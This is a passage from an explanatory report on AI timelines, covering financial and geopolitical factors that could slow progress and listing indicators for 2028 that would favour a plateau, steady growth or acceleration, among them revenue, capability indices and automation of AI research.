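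Companies may have financial reasons to welcome a pause. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) notes that they must pay for each new round of research while also securing computers to serve customers. A coordinated slowdown could relieve the pressure, though there is no public evidence that costs motivated the calls for one. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a company that trains smaller models in 2027 is being careful or running short of money.

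A war over Taiwan could unintentionally slow AI progress. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Todd expects an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of new AI chips, perhaps for a couple of years. Developers could keep working with the chips they had.

### Signs to look for by the end of 2028

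Revenue is the simplest test for a plateau. If it tripled each year from an annual rate of about $100 billion in late 2026, it would reach $900 billion two years later. A figure below $300 billion at that point would suggest that companies were running out of work that AI could do. Very high revenue would be evidence against a plateau but wouldn't distinguish steady growth from acceleration well, since a company close to automating its research might keep its chips for its own use.

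The best sign of acceleration would be capabilities improving faster while growth in compute slowed. If the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 30 points in each of the next two years, about twice the recent rate, while chip supply grew no faster than it does now, that would be strong evidence for Patel's view. A single jump would be weaker evidence, because one unusually large model could cause it.

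Sarma and colleagues propose abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines if AI either completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI looks close to meeting the first condition on METR's tests, but completing such a project in a real company would be more convincing. If Claude's share of research at Anthropic keeps rising, the company may soon report that the second has been met. Narayanan's objection would still apply unless the models were also improving faster.

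Erdil made two easily checked predictions for 2027. AI should be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam, and to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If it can do neither, progress outside mathematics and code is slower than even the steady path assumes. Success at both would support steady growth over a plateau, but would be little evidence for or against acceleration, which Kokotajlo expects to bring superintelligence in the same year.

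The end of 2028 will also test their disagreement about an intelligence explosion. An observer who had trusted both equally should favor Erdil by about 1.6 to 1 (0.8 to 0.5) if no explosion has happened by then, and Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if one has.
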